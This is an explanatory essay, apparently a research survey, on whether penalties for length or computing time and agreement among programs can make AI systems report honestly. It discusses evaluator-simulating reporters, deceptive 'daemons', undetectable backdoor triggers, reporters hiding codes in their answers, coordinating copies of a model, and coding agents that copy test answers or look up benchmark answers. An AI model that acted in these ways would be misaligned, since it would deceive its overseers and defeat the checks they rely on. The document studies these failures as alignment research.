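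A program can also be wrong because it computes something else that agrees with the truth on every scored question, as an evaluation simulator does. The simulator does not contain the honest reporter, so we cannot infer which of the two is shorter from the fact that exceptions require extra code.

### How simulating a person can take less code

A penalty on length seems at first to favour the honest reporter. An evaluation simulator must contain a person's whole picture of the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it, while the honest reporter only needs a kind of dictionary that specifies where the AI model represents each thing people ask about. People could increase the difference in length by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The dictionary would then need only a few entries, but the simulator would still need nearly all of its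 contents.

Christiano and colleagues offer the counterexample that a single entry could be very long. To count the people in a room, a reporter attached to a model that represents solid bodies might need only a short rule. If the model represents molecules, the rule must also specify which arrangements of molecules make up a person, and representing atoms or physical fields would add further layers. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic and that the layers could not continue forever, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. The simulator avoids this problem because it needs only the footage that the model predicts, and its length depends on the person it imitates.

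Suppose the honest reporter is always 0.1 percent as long as the model it reads, and the simulator is always one million bits long.

| Length of the model | Honest reporter | Simulator | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million bits | 100,000 bits | 1 million bits | Honest reporter |
| 1 billion bits | 1 million bits | 1 million bits | Neither |
| 10 billion bits | 10 million bits | 1 million bits | Simulator |

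The crossing point is the simulator's length divided by the honest reporter's share of the model. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, which is probably far too little to simulate an expert. A simulator of 10 billion bits would put the crossing point at a model of 10 trillion bits. A longer simulator raises the crossing point, but a large enough model will still reach it if the simulator's length stays fixed.

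### Whether the honest reporter must keep growing

In later discussions of the problem, Christiano explained that the honest reporter's complexity can grow without limit, but probably not out of proportion to the model's. He counts something as the model's knowledge only if the model uses it to make better predictions. The model then already does most of the computation needed to find it out, so the reporter should not need to be much more complex than the model, apart from an amount that depends on the people asking.

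This suggests that an honest reporter could be practical to train, since training it alongside the model might not be much harder than training the model alone. But it does not show that training would select one. In the table, the honest reporter is not selected even though it is never longer than a thousandth of the model's length.

The argument also depends on a narrow idea of knowledge. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and nothing behind the screen ever affects the footage, the model can predict the footage without working out what happens behind it. By Christiano's definition, the model may then not know whether the diamond is safe, which is what the owner wants to find out.

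The simulator might have to grow too. Christiano and colleagues imagine evaluators who have used AI assistance to learn as much as their computing budget allows, so with a bigger budget they would know more, and the simulator would have more to imitate. If the simulator's length were one million bits plus 0.05 percent of the model's length, the crossing in the example would move from one billion to two billion bits. If the percentage were 0.2, the honest reporter would always be shorter.

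Christiano accepted that something like this could happen, but thought it more plausible for computing time than for length. There may be a limit to how complex the best human understanding can become. The assistants might also share most of their knowledge with the model, in which case a simulator could use that knowledge without getting longer.

### Penalties on computing time

A time penalty is more likely to favour honesty. The simulator must work out what a person would conclude from all the evidence, even to answer one question. The honest reporter can reuse conclusions that the model has already reached, and the time this saves may increase as the model gets larger.

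However, reading a large model also takes time. If the model keeps track of 10¹³ separate facts and the reporter has to look at one in a million of them, it still has to look at ten million facts per question. The simulator could do less work than this if the training questions are easy for people. Making the questions harder helps only if the honest reporter can still answer them. Decoding an encrypted message, for example, would probably be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would slow the simulator but not the honest reporter, and they consider this penalty the most hopeful of those they had discussed up to that point.

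They also consider penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the model's calculations. Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the model has calculated that the theft happens, but the simulator has to wait until the model has calculated whether people will see the rip.

A more careful thief instead tampers with the camera first, so thoroughly that nobody could notice, and steals the diamond only if the tampering works. At that point the model can already determine what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter could then answer "safe" as soon as it found that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing a wrong answer, the penalty favors it.

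### Penalties on inconsistency

People could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. If two thefts are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case may be simulating a person. A simulator that processes each case separately would not detect the mismatch. To avoid it, the simulator would have to account for other cases that people might compare, and it could not predict which ones they would choose.

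Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could still give consistent answers. If it could not, consistency alone would establish the truth. But people often have to choose between several consistent explanations, and they do so partly by preferring simple ones.

Finding such a story might also take little computation. Suppose a person's picture of the world has *N* parts, the AI model has 10¹² × *N*, and the dishonest reporter uses an intermediate picture with 2*N* parts to find and correct the person's most suspicious errors. If the work is proportional to the number of parts, consulting the intermediate picture a million times would take 1/500,000 of the work of going through the AI model once.

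Such a small picture would presumably leave out many things that the large model represents, but it might still include the biggest differences between the model and the person's beliefs, which people are most likely to notice. The dishonest reporter would then be slightly less consistent than the honest one but much faster, and which scored better would depend on how heavily people weighted each penalty. They could give consistency overwhelming weight, but this would be risky because people are themselves wrong about which facts go together. An honest reporter might then look less consistent than one that reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might yet give honesty a large advantage.

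### Proposals from the 2022 competition

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for solving the problem in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes. A simulator can defeat a reward for varied answers by varying its answers at random, so some entrants proposed instead rewarding answers that help a second AI system with a task, such as predicting the model's internal state. Random variation should be much less useful for earning this reward.

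The reporter could respond by hiding a code in its answers. For example, it might answer "yes" or "no" to a question about the far side of the moon to pass on unrelated information. People could make this harder by restricting the wording of answers and asking only relevant questions. But the evidence will leave some relevant facts open, particularly when someone may have tampered with the camera, and a dishonest reporter could hide its code in answers about those facts.

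Another proposal was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, for example, a fake screen might go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The thefts hardly differ, so an honest reporter's answers would hardly change, while a simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe" once the video no longer showed the screen going up. Applying this penalty requires recognising small changes in the world from the model's internal state. If the model stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change to the state but may reverse what it represents, so the penalty could fall on the honest reporter instead.

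Perhaps the most interesting proposal was to start with a small model, for which an honest reporter can be short, then update the reporter as the model grows and penalise only the length of each update. In the earlier example, an honest reporter for a model of 10 billion bits is ten times as long as the simulator. But if the model grows by 1 percent, or 100 million bits, the honest reporter needs only another 100,000 bits, whereas switching to the simulator would take a million. The penalty therefore favours the honest reporter at each update, though it would favour the simulator in a search from scratch.

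The Alignment Research Center compares this to the common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that starts out honest will stay honest because small updates preserve its honesty. The proposal could fail if the model develops a completely new way of predicting the world. The new method might have little influence on the predictions at first, but the honest reporter would need a whole new dictionary for it all at once. If that dictionary took more than a million bits, adding the simulator would take fewer. The reporter could then be honest about knowledge the model stores in the old way and simulate people for the rest.

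### Whether the smallest program can be deceptive

An evaluation simulator need not have any goals of its own. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano considered a program that does, which he called a "daemon". It predicts well only because it has worked out that people keep programs that predict well. If conditions changed, it might predict badly to further its goals. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could be a daemon. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations without loops, so its size measures the total computation it performs.

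Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not be a daemon. Before it predicts, a daemon must work out whether predicting well serves its goal. A circuit that always tries to predict well can skip this step, so it should be smaller. This argument is similar to Barstad's for limiting computation. Christiano had no proof. The natural proof would give a method for shrinking any daemon, but he pointed out that no efficient method can do this if the daemon's workings are sufficiently scrambled.

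He was much more worried about searches for the shortest program without any limit on computation. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) explains why. A short program can state a simple goal and then search through an enormous number of plans to achieve it. For a complex enough task, the shortest program that succeeds may well work this way. Most simple goals are not the one people wanted, but a program with almost any goal might benefit from doing well in training so that people keep it. Checking whether training is over may add little to the program's length, but it takes time on every run, so penalizing slow programs seems like a natural remedy.

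Hubinger argues that the remedy can fail if the smallest circuit itself does some learning. Suppose a circuit must handle many tasks, each of which is to classify images using a new set of labelled examples. If, for illustration, storing a ready-made solution took 1,000 operations per task and a general learning method took a million in total, the learning method would be smaller once there were more than 1,000 tasks. But it might find its solutions by searching for short programs, and one of those might be deceptive. The penalty applies to the computation of the whole circuit, so it does not make the learning method inside favour fast solutions over short ones.

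Readers of the post questioned whether the fastest program would learn. People use machine learning because they do not know how to write, say, a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit could still contain one. Hubinger replied that for some sets of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, a general search is probably hard to beat. Another reader pointed out that the formal proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its assumptions that learning is the smallest solution and that it produces deception on some task. It shows that a speed penalty does not guarantee honesty, and Hubinger leaves open whether one could be part of a solution.

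### When people can detect a hidden exception

If penalties do not prevent exceptions, people might still be able to detect them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a program that answers yes or no. One input, called the trigger, is then chosen at random, and the attacker produces a second program that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the original program with an ordinary input or the altered program with the trigger, can read all the code, and has to tell which pair it is.

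If the defender has unlimited computing power, its success depends on how flexible the permitted programs are. The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which these programs can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can be almost certain of winning if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,024. If a program can be any table of answers, the VC dimension is 1,024, and the attacker can change a single entry without leaving any sign of which table was the original. Now suppose every program must have the form "yes from *t* upwards, otherwise no". The VC dimension of this set of programs is 1. The attacker can change the answer on the trigger only by moving *t* past it, which also changes every answer in between. An attacker who may change at most ten answers can therefore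 succeed only if the trigger is within ten places of *t*, which has a probability of about 2 percent.

The defender wins by training new programs, each on a small sample of the suspect program's answers. If one answer in 10,000 is altered and each sample contains 1,000 answers, about 90 percent of the new programs are trained on no altered answers. The defender compares the suspect program's answer with the majority vote of the new programs and treats a disagreement as a sign that the answer was altered.

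According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, this method probably would not work against a system that deceives people on purpose. The trigger in the game is random, but a deceptive system would choose when to misbehave. New programs trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

In practice, defenders also have limited computing time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that defenders can efficiently detect hidden exceptions in any class of programs that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, and in some classes that it cannot. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, some programs can contain exceptions that no efficient method can detect, even with access to all the code. These results support Barstad's idea of restricting the language systems write programs in, since a sufficiently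 restricted class avoids the problem. But such a class may be too limited for the tasks people care about most. The Alignment Research Center suggests that observing the whole training process might provide the information that is hidden in the finished program.

### Where each side is right

Barstad's claim that a program needs extra code to fail selectively is strongest for tasks that require a general method, such as multiplication, sorting and probably chess. People can also mark these tasks without relying on their own opinions, so an evaluation simulator has no mistaken evaluator to imitate.

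The counterexamples from Christiano and colleagues are strongest when people score the outputs using their own judgement and the truth can be found only inside a large, unfamiliar model. Writing a separate program does not necessarily help. In the example of the engineer reviewing code, an honest program needs a rule about the largest whole number a computer can store. If no scored example depends on this rule, a program that imitates the engineer can leave it out. A penalty on length then favours the imitation because it is shorter, just as it favours the wrong rule for leap years.

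If the question is what a reviewer would say about an argument, however, a program can answer honestly by simulating the reviewer. The predictors in Barstad's argument networks answer questions of this kind, so the shorter length of simulating programs favours honesty here. A program that predicts reviewers correctly except on dangerous texts would need an exception, which Barstad's penalties discourage. Short predictors do not solve the separate problem of whether the reviewers are right.

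Rewarding generality could also backfire. The Alignment Research Center mentions the worry that pursuing goals may be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives, in which case many penalties meant to favour simple behaviour would instead favour deception. A calculator with a special case for 237 + 418 looks suspicious, but a system that does whatever helps it survive training needs no special cases.

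### What trained networks prefer

The arguments so far assume a search that finds the program with the lowest penalty. Ordinary training does not directly penalize length or speed. A standard network performs the same number of operations on every input of a given length, so training it does not reward quicker solutions. But training often includes weight decay, which pushes the network's adjustable numbers towards zero, and some theory now connects this to program length.

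Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their numbers with fixed precision. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes some function, and *W* the smallest weight norm, suitably scaled, of any such network that computes it. (The weight norm measures the overall size of the network's numbers.) Musat proves that

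*W* ~ *K* / log₂ *K*,

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K* grows.

This link is too coarse to settle whether training removes exceptions. For a program of one million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,172. Adding a 1,000-bit exception raises it to about 50,218, an increase of less than 0.1 percent. The theorem does not guarantee that the approximation is this accurate at this length, so a network with the exception could have a smaller norm than one without it. The theorem also concerns the best possible network, which training may not find. And because *K* ignores computing time, Hubinger's worry about short programs that search through vast numbers of plans would apply again if the match were close.

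Even a firm preference for simple programs would not prove that their answers carry over to new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why networks often do well on new data, and finds that they rely on the simplicity of individual models, whereas the classical theory concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models. Suppose people list 1,000 rules in advance and test them on 2,000 random inputs. A rule that is wrong on at least 1 percent of inputs passes all 2,000 tests with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that any such rule passes is below two in a million. This bound holds however long the individual rules are, because the list is short. No comparable proof exists for choosing the simplest of a vast number of models, and even the classical proof needs test inputs drawn at random from the inputs that matter.

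Experiments suggest that the simplest rule that fits is often the wrong one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the right answer, but its colour was an easier and less reliable clue. Each image also contained a small watermark, which could improve predictions if the network memorised many patterns, but might mislead it in new conditions. Their theory predicts that a network trained on *N* images will use the rule with the lowest value of

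*L* + *N* × *d*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *d* is the average number of extra bits per image needed to correct its predictions. The table uses invented values to show how the preferred rule changes.

| Clue | *L* | *d* | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 100,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 50,100 | 500,100 |
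| Shape | 5,100 | 0.1 | 5,200 | 15,100 | 105,100 |
| Watermark | 50,100 | 0 | 50,100 | 50,100 | 50,100 |

The theory predicts that a network trained on few images relies on colour, one trained on more relies on shape, and one trained on a great many relies on the watermark. The networks in the experiments switched clues in this way. They therefore tended towards simple rules, but learned the intended rule only within a certain range of data.

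The same formula applies to honest answers. An evaluator's predictable mistakes resemble the watermark, because imitating them takes a network a lot of learning but improves its predictions. With enough examples, the network learns the simulator even if it is longer than the honest rule. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the honest rule and the simulator both have a *d* of zero. The number of examples then makes no difference, and the network should learn whichever is shorter.

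## Whether agreement among programs shows that they are right

Even if short or fast programs are not reliably honest, people can check whether the accepted programs agree. A contradiction, which Barstad calls wiggle room, shows that at least one program is wrong. It is less clear what matching answers show.

### Why people might see no disagreement

People who report that the accepted programs agree could mean one of three things. They could mean unanimity, where no two accepted programs disagree about the input. They could mean that a search for two that disagree found none, though such a pair may exist. Or they could mean that they asked a model for a program ten times and got ten that agree, without anyone looking for a different one.

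Unanimity is the strongest form of agreement. If all accepted programs give the same answer and at least one of them is right, then the answer is right. Without the second condition, they could all agree on a wrong answer, as they might if they all counted every fourth year as a leap year.

People can sometimes establish that all programs meeting the requirements agree. For formulas of the form *a* × *x* + *b*, for example, exact tests on two different inputs determine both *a* and *b*. An ordinary programming language allows far too many programs to compare, so people usually know only that a search found no program that disagrees, or that a sample of programs gave the same answer. How strongly this evidence supports the answer depends on how often programs agree on a wrong one.

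### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program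 had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the 241 yes-or-no outputs for each input with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when only about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. The California version failed 936 times in total, so the two would be expected to share only 0.3 failures if they failed independently.

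Using two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, all of them involved versions from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, strict requirements could make the surviving programs' mistakes more alike.

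The same data are more encouraging about comparing many programs. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on any one input, so at least 19 were right on each input, and comparing all 27 would have revealed every failure recorded in the experiment. However, Knight and Leveson could count only failures that the gold program did not share. They acknowledged that all 28 programs could have shared a fault, though they thought it very unlikely.

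Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They collected 48 programs in three languages that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Programs with this fault would wrongly agree that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

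Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for majorities of three. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of voting on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Votes among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement they would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and only 27 percent when all three programs came from the same model.

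They also found that failures coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows. Agreement may therefore be weaker evidence of correctness on untestable inputs, if these resemble the extreme cases more than the ordinary ones.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently in the most critical software, where failures must be extremely rare. Showing with 95 percent confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

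### Ten programs with the same misreading

Some tools for detecting vague instructions rely on the assumption that a model given an ambiguous task will write programs that behave differently from one another. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*.

They asked a model for programs one at a time and ran each on a set of test inputs. They put two programs in the same group if their outputs matched on every input. They stopped when a second group appeared or when they reached a limit, which was ten programs in the main experiments. The tasks came from three benchmarks: 378 basic Python problems from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval, and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench.

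One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "apple", Claude's programs would return 7.5, the largest number. The benchmark's author wanted the largest whole number, which is 3. Claude read the task the same way every time, so nothing in its programs showed that the task was unclear.

On the original benchmarks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong on about 3 percent of HumanEval tasks, 10 to 11 percent of MBPP tasks (the paper also gives a range of 10 to 16 percent) and up to 32 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks. On versions of MBPP with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, this happened on 23 to 55 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

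Agreement among the programs was still some evidence that they were right. The table uses the paper's results for GPT-4.1-mini on the flawed descriptions. We get the last column by dividing the share of tasks on which all ten programs agreed and were wrong by the share on which all ten agreed.

| Tasks | Single program wrong | All ten agree | Wrong when all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, underspecified | 29% | 76% | 14% |
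| MBPP, ambiguous | 64% | 50% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 67% | 56% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 89% | 57% | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 75% | 53% | 60% |

Agreement halved the chance of error on HumanEval but made almost no difference on the contradictory MBPP tasks. A program counted as wrong if it failed tests written for one intended reading of the task, though some of the other readings were probably reasonable.

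Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which the model asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and a second model that knew the intended behaviour answered. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct answers rose from 36 to 51 percent. By then the programs agreed on every task, so they agreed on a wrong answer in the other 49 percent, up from 23 percent before any questions. One reason is that the model could ask only about differences among the programs it had happened to write. People who tighten a requirement each time they find a contradiction could likewise end up with no contradictions and many wrong answers.

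### What repeated sampling can rule out

Suppose a share *ε* of the programs a model would write for a task behave differently from the rest. The chance that *k* independent samples include none of them is (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. To keep this chance below *δ*, people need

*k* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *ε*).

If ten programs match, people can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 26 percent of the model's programs would behave differently. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 matching programs.

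Even then, the bound covers only programs the same model would write for the same request, and only their behaviour on the inputs used in the comparison. It does not limit the chance that the common answer is wrong. A model that always misreads a task in the same way would produce 300 matching programs, and taking more samples would not reveal the error. When Richter and Papadakis increased the number of samples from 10 to 25, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unanimous wrong answers fell from 32 to 26 percent on LiveCodeBench and from 11 to 8.5 percent on MBPP, but stayed at 3 percent on HumanEval.

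Asking several models for programs reveals more differences than asking one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, gave models deliberately ambiguous versions of 164 programming tasks. Pairs of GPT-4 programs behaved differently on at least one test 31 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for pairs drawn from the programs of five models. With the original, clearer descriptions, the figures were 23 and 51 percent, so much of the disagreement between models probably comes from ordinary mistakes, not from different readings of the task.

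### Looking for disagreement on purpose

Repeated sampling reveals another answer only if a model happens to give it, but some methods look for one deliberately. In query by committee, a method from 1992, researchers keep several models that fit all the data so far and find an input on which the models disagree. They then get the right answer for that input, discard the models that got it wrong, and repeat.

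For the earlier programs that answer "yes" from some number *t* upwards, *t* could be any of 1,024 numbers. Each answer about the middle of the remaining range eliminates half the candidates, so ten answers are enough to determine *t*. This works well inside the testable range, but nobody can supply the answers needed to resolve disagreements that the committee reveals outside it.

Researchers can also train two networks to fit the same labelled data while differing elsewhere. Training might minimise

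*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *λ* × *A*,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two networks' errors on the labelled data, *A* measures how often they agree on a set of unlabelled inputs, and *λ* sets how much that agreement counts against them. If colour and shape both predict the label in the training images, one network might learn to use colour and the other shape. Nobody needs to know the right answers on the unlabelled inputs.

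Researchers can almost always make a flexible enough network disagree with another, just as whoever wrote program C could choose any output for a square with a side of 101. The disagreement is more informative if both networks must also do nearly as well as the best available program on length, computing time and whatever else people reward, as in Barstad's competition.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) go further and try to prove that no disagreement remains. They start with a set of causal models that all fit the observations. By default, their method finds the lowest-cost intervention about which two of the models disagree, carries it out on the real system and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining models agree about every intervention below a chosen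 cost.

For example, suppose a lamp has always been on when switches A, B and C were all on, and off when all three were off. The candidate models are that the lamp needs A, that it needs B, that it needs both, or that either is enough. Starting with all three switches on, someone turns off A, and the lamp stays on. This eliminates "A" and "both". They turn A back on and turn off B, and the lamp again stays on, which eliminates "B". Only "either" is left, so the method certifies its predictions for every change to a single switch.

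If one of the four candidates is correct, those predictions are right even for changes nobody tried. But the lamp might depend only on C. Both experiments would then have had the same results, and the certified model would wrongly predict that the lamp stays on when someone turns off C.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that read images of three coloured digits. Each digit's colour was correlated with its size, so the original images could not show whether a network relied on shape or colour. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network worked, and every certificate was valid when the candidate accounts included the true one. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, certificates could be invalid without any warning. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69 percent of the invalid certificates.

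Of these methods, this one comes closest to establishing unanimity. It still requires experiments on the real system and a list of candidates that includes the truth, and people will often have neither for questions they cannot check.

### Whether paying for contradictions is a stronger test

Barstad would probably reply that nobody asked the models in the sampling experiments to disagree. A model that takes "maximum value" to mean the largest number has no reason to write a second program that returns the largest whole number. A system and its rivals would have a reason to write one if the system earned points for contradictions.

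Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, created 40 short programming tasks, each with a description that deliberately left one question open. For example, a function that computes the volume of a sphere might either reject a negative radius or use it in the formula. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had to list the open questions, write two programs that resolved each question differently, and find an input on which the programs' outputs differed. Each model found an input that separated the two readings of the deliberately open question in 37 of the 40 tasks. When the models only listed the questions and suggested inputs, without writing and running the programs, they succeeded in 31 and 36 tasks. By contrast, 43 percent of 600 ordinary test suites written by models contained no test that could tell the two readings apart.

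The experiment by Knight and Leveson also supports Barstad on one point. A majority vote fails if most versions are wrong, but one correct program is enough to contradict the others. A large and varied group of competitors therefore has a good chance of exposing an error that most of them make.

However, a reward does not help a system that cannot think of the right answer. If all the competitors learned chemistry from literature with the same mistake, perhaps none of them will write a program that contradicts it. Varying the requirements, as Barstad's test for second-level wiggle room does, would not help either unless a variation led some system to the right answer.

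The competitors might also coordinate, even without communicating. Suppose ten systems have found the same contradiction and each independently has a 30 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that none reveals it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If the ten are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is 70 percent. Only Barstad's assumption that every system maximises its score on each request rules out such coordination.

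### Measuring what a search misses

As an earlier calculation showed, a failed search means much less if the search misses half of the contradictions that exist. More generally, let *w* be the chance, before the search, that the requirements allow a contradiction, and *m* the chance that the search misses it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a contradiction exists is

*w* × *m* / (*w* × *m* + 1 − *w*).

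If *w* is 60 percent, the result is 43 percent when *m* is 50 percent and 10 percent when *m* is 7.5 percent.

People could estimate *m* by planting contradictions. They would choose requirements that they know accept two contradictory programs, keep the pair secret, and run the search with the usual rewards and computing power. Mitsui's tasks are a small example of such a trial, and the models missed 3 of 40, or 7.5 percent. With so few tasks, the real rate could plausibly be as high as 18 percent, which would raise the 10 percent in the calculation to 21 percent.

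However, more tasks would not show whether planted contradictions resemble the ones people worry about. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted Mitsui's tasks and was also one of the two models that searched them, so the tasks may include few questions that it would overlook. A better trial would have a stronger system plant the contradictions and weaker ones search for them. If the miss rate rose from 5 to 40 percent as the gap in ability grew, people should not assume that a search would find contradictions visible only to a still stronger system. Researchers could also imitate a shared blind spot by training all the searching systems without some piece of knowledge, such as how to find the smallest circle around three points, and checking whether any of them worked it out.

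Running two separate searches and comparing their results is another way to estimate what a search misses. Suppose the first finds 30 contradictions and the second finds 20, including 15 of the first search's 30. If the searches are independent, the second probably found about half of all contradictions, which suggests a total of 40. Together they found 35, so about five remain. But if both tend to find the same easy contradictions, the overlap is misleadingly large and more than five remain. The estimate therefore depends on the kind of independence that was missing in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

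Some contradictions may also be impossible to find in practice because they depend on the cryptographically hidden exceptions described in the previous section. A search could find every contradiction that people planted in ordinary ways and still miss nearly all the ones that depend on hidden exceptions. Only the author would be likely to reveal those, so people would again depend on the author wanting the points.

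## What experiments show about behaviour on unchecked cases

Arguments about simplicity and agreement don't show how often good behaviour on checked cases carries over to unchecked ones in practice. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a well-known failure in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers can expose this mistake by moving the coin, but they can't run such a test on cases they have no way to check. They therefore simulate the problem using cases they can check, and withhold the answers from a program, a training method or a detector.

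### Programs that pass the tests but fail a review

Much of the evidence comes from computer code, which people can test automatically and then examine more carefully. A program that passes its tests can still be wrong, for different reasons. Suppose an AI agent must write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 1901 to 2099. If the agent overlooks the rule about century years and checks only whether the year is divisible by four, it has made an honest error. If it tries formulas until one passes the tests, that formula may fit only those years, which is overfitting. If it copies the expected answers from the tests into its program, it is gaming the tests. Adding tests would help with the first two failures, but an agent that can see the new tests can copy their answers too.

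SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent has to repair the code, and it succeeds if the result passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this standard with the judgement of the projects' maintainers. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each one.

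The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent became an adjusted score of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests alone.

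Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored a project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. METR also tried counting a change as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, but the scores were still only about half as high as those from the tests. These results show what was wrong with the code, but not whether the model made an honest mistake or gamed the tests. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

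Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, scores agents using tests hidden from the agent and a maintainer's list of criteria, such as whether the change breaks anything else. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Cognition launched version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 percent, the best result in its comparison.

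Models can also score highly on published tests because they have seen the answers. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026), OpenAI stopped considering the benchmark useful in February, partly because models had seen some of the problems during training. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

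In all these studies, somebody could check the cases that the tests missed. The studies show that experts find many faults that tests miss, but not how many the experts miss too.

### When the tests contradict the task

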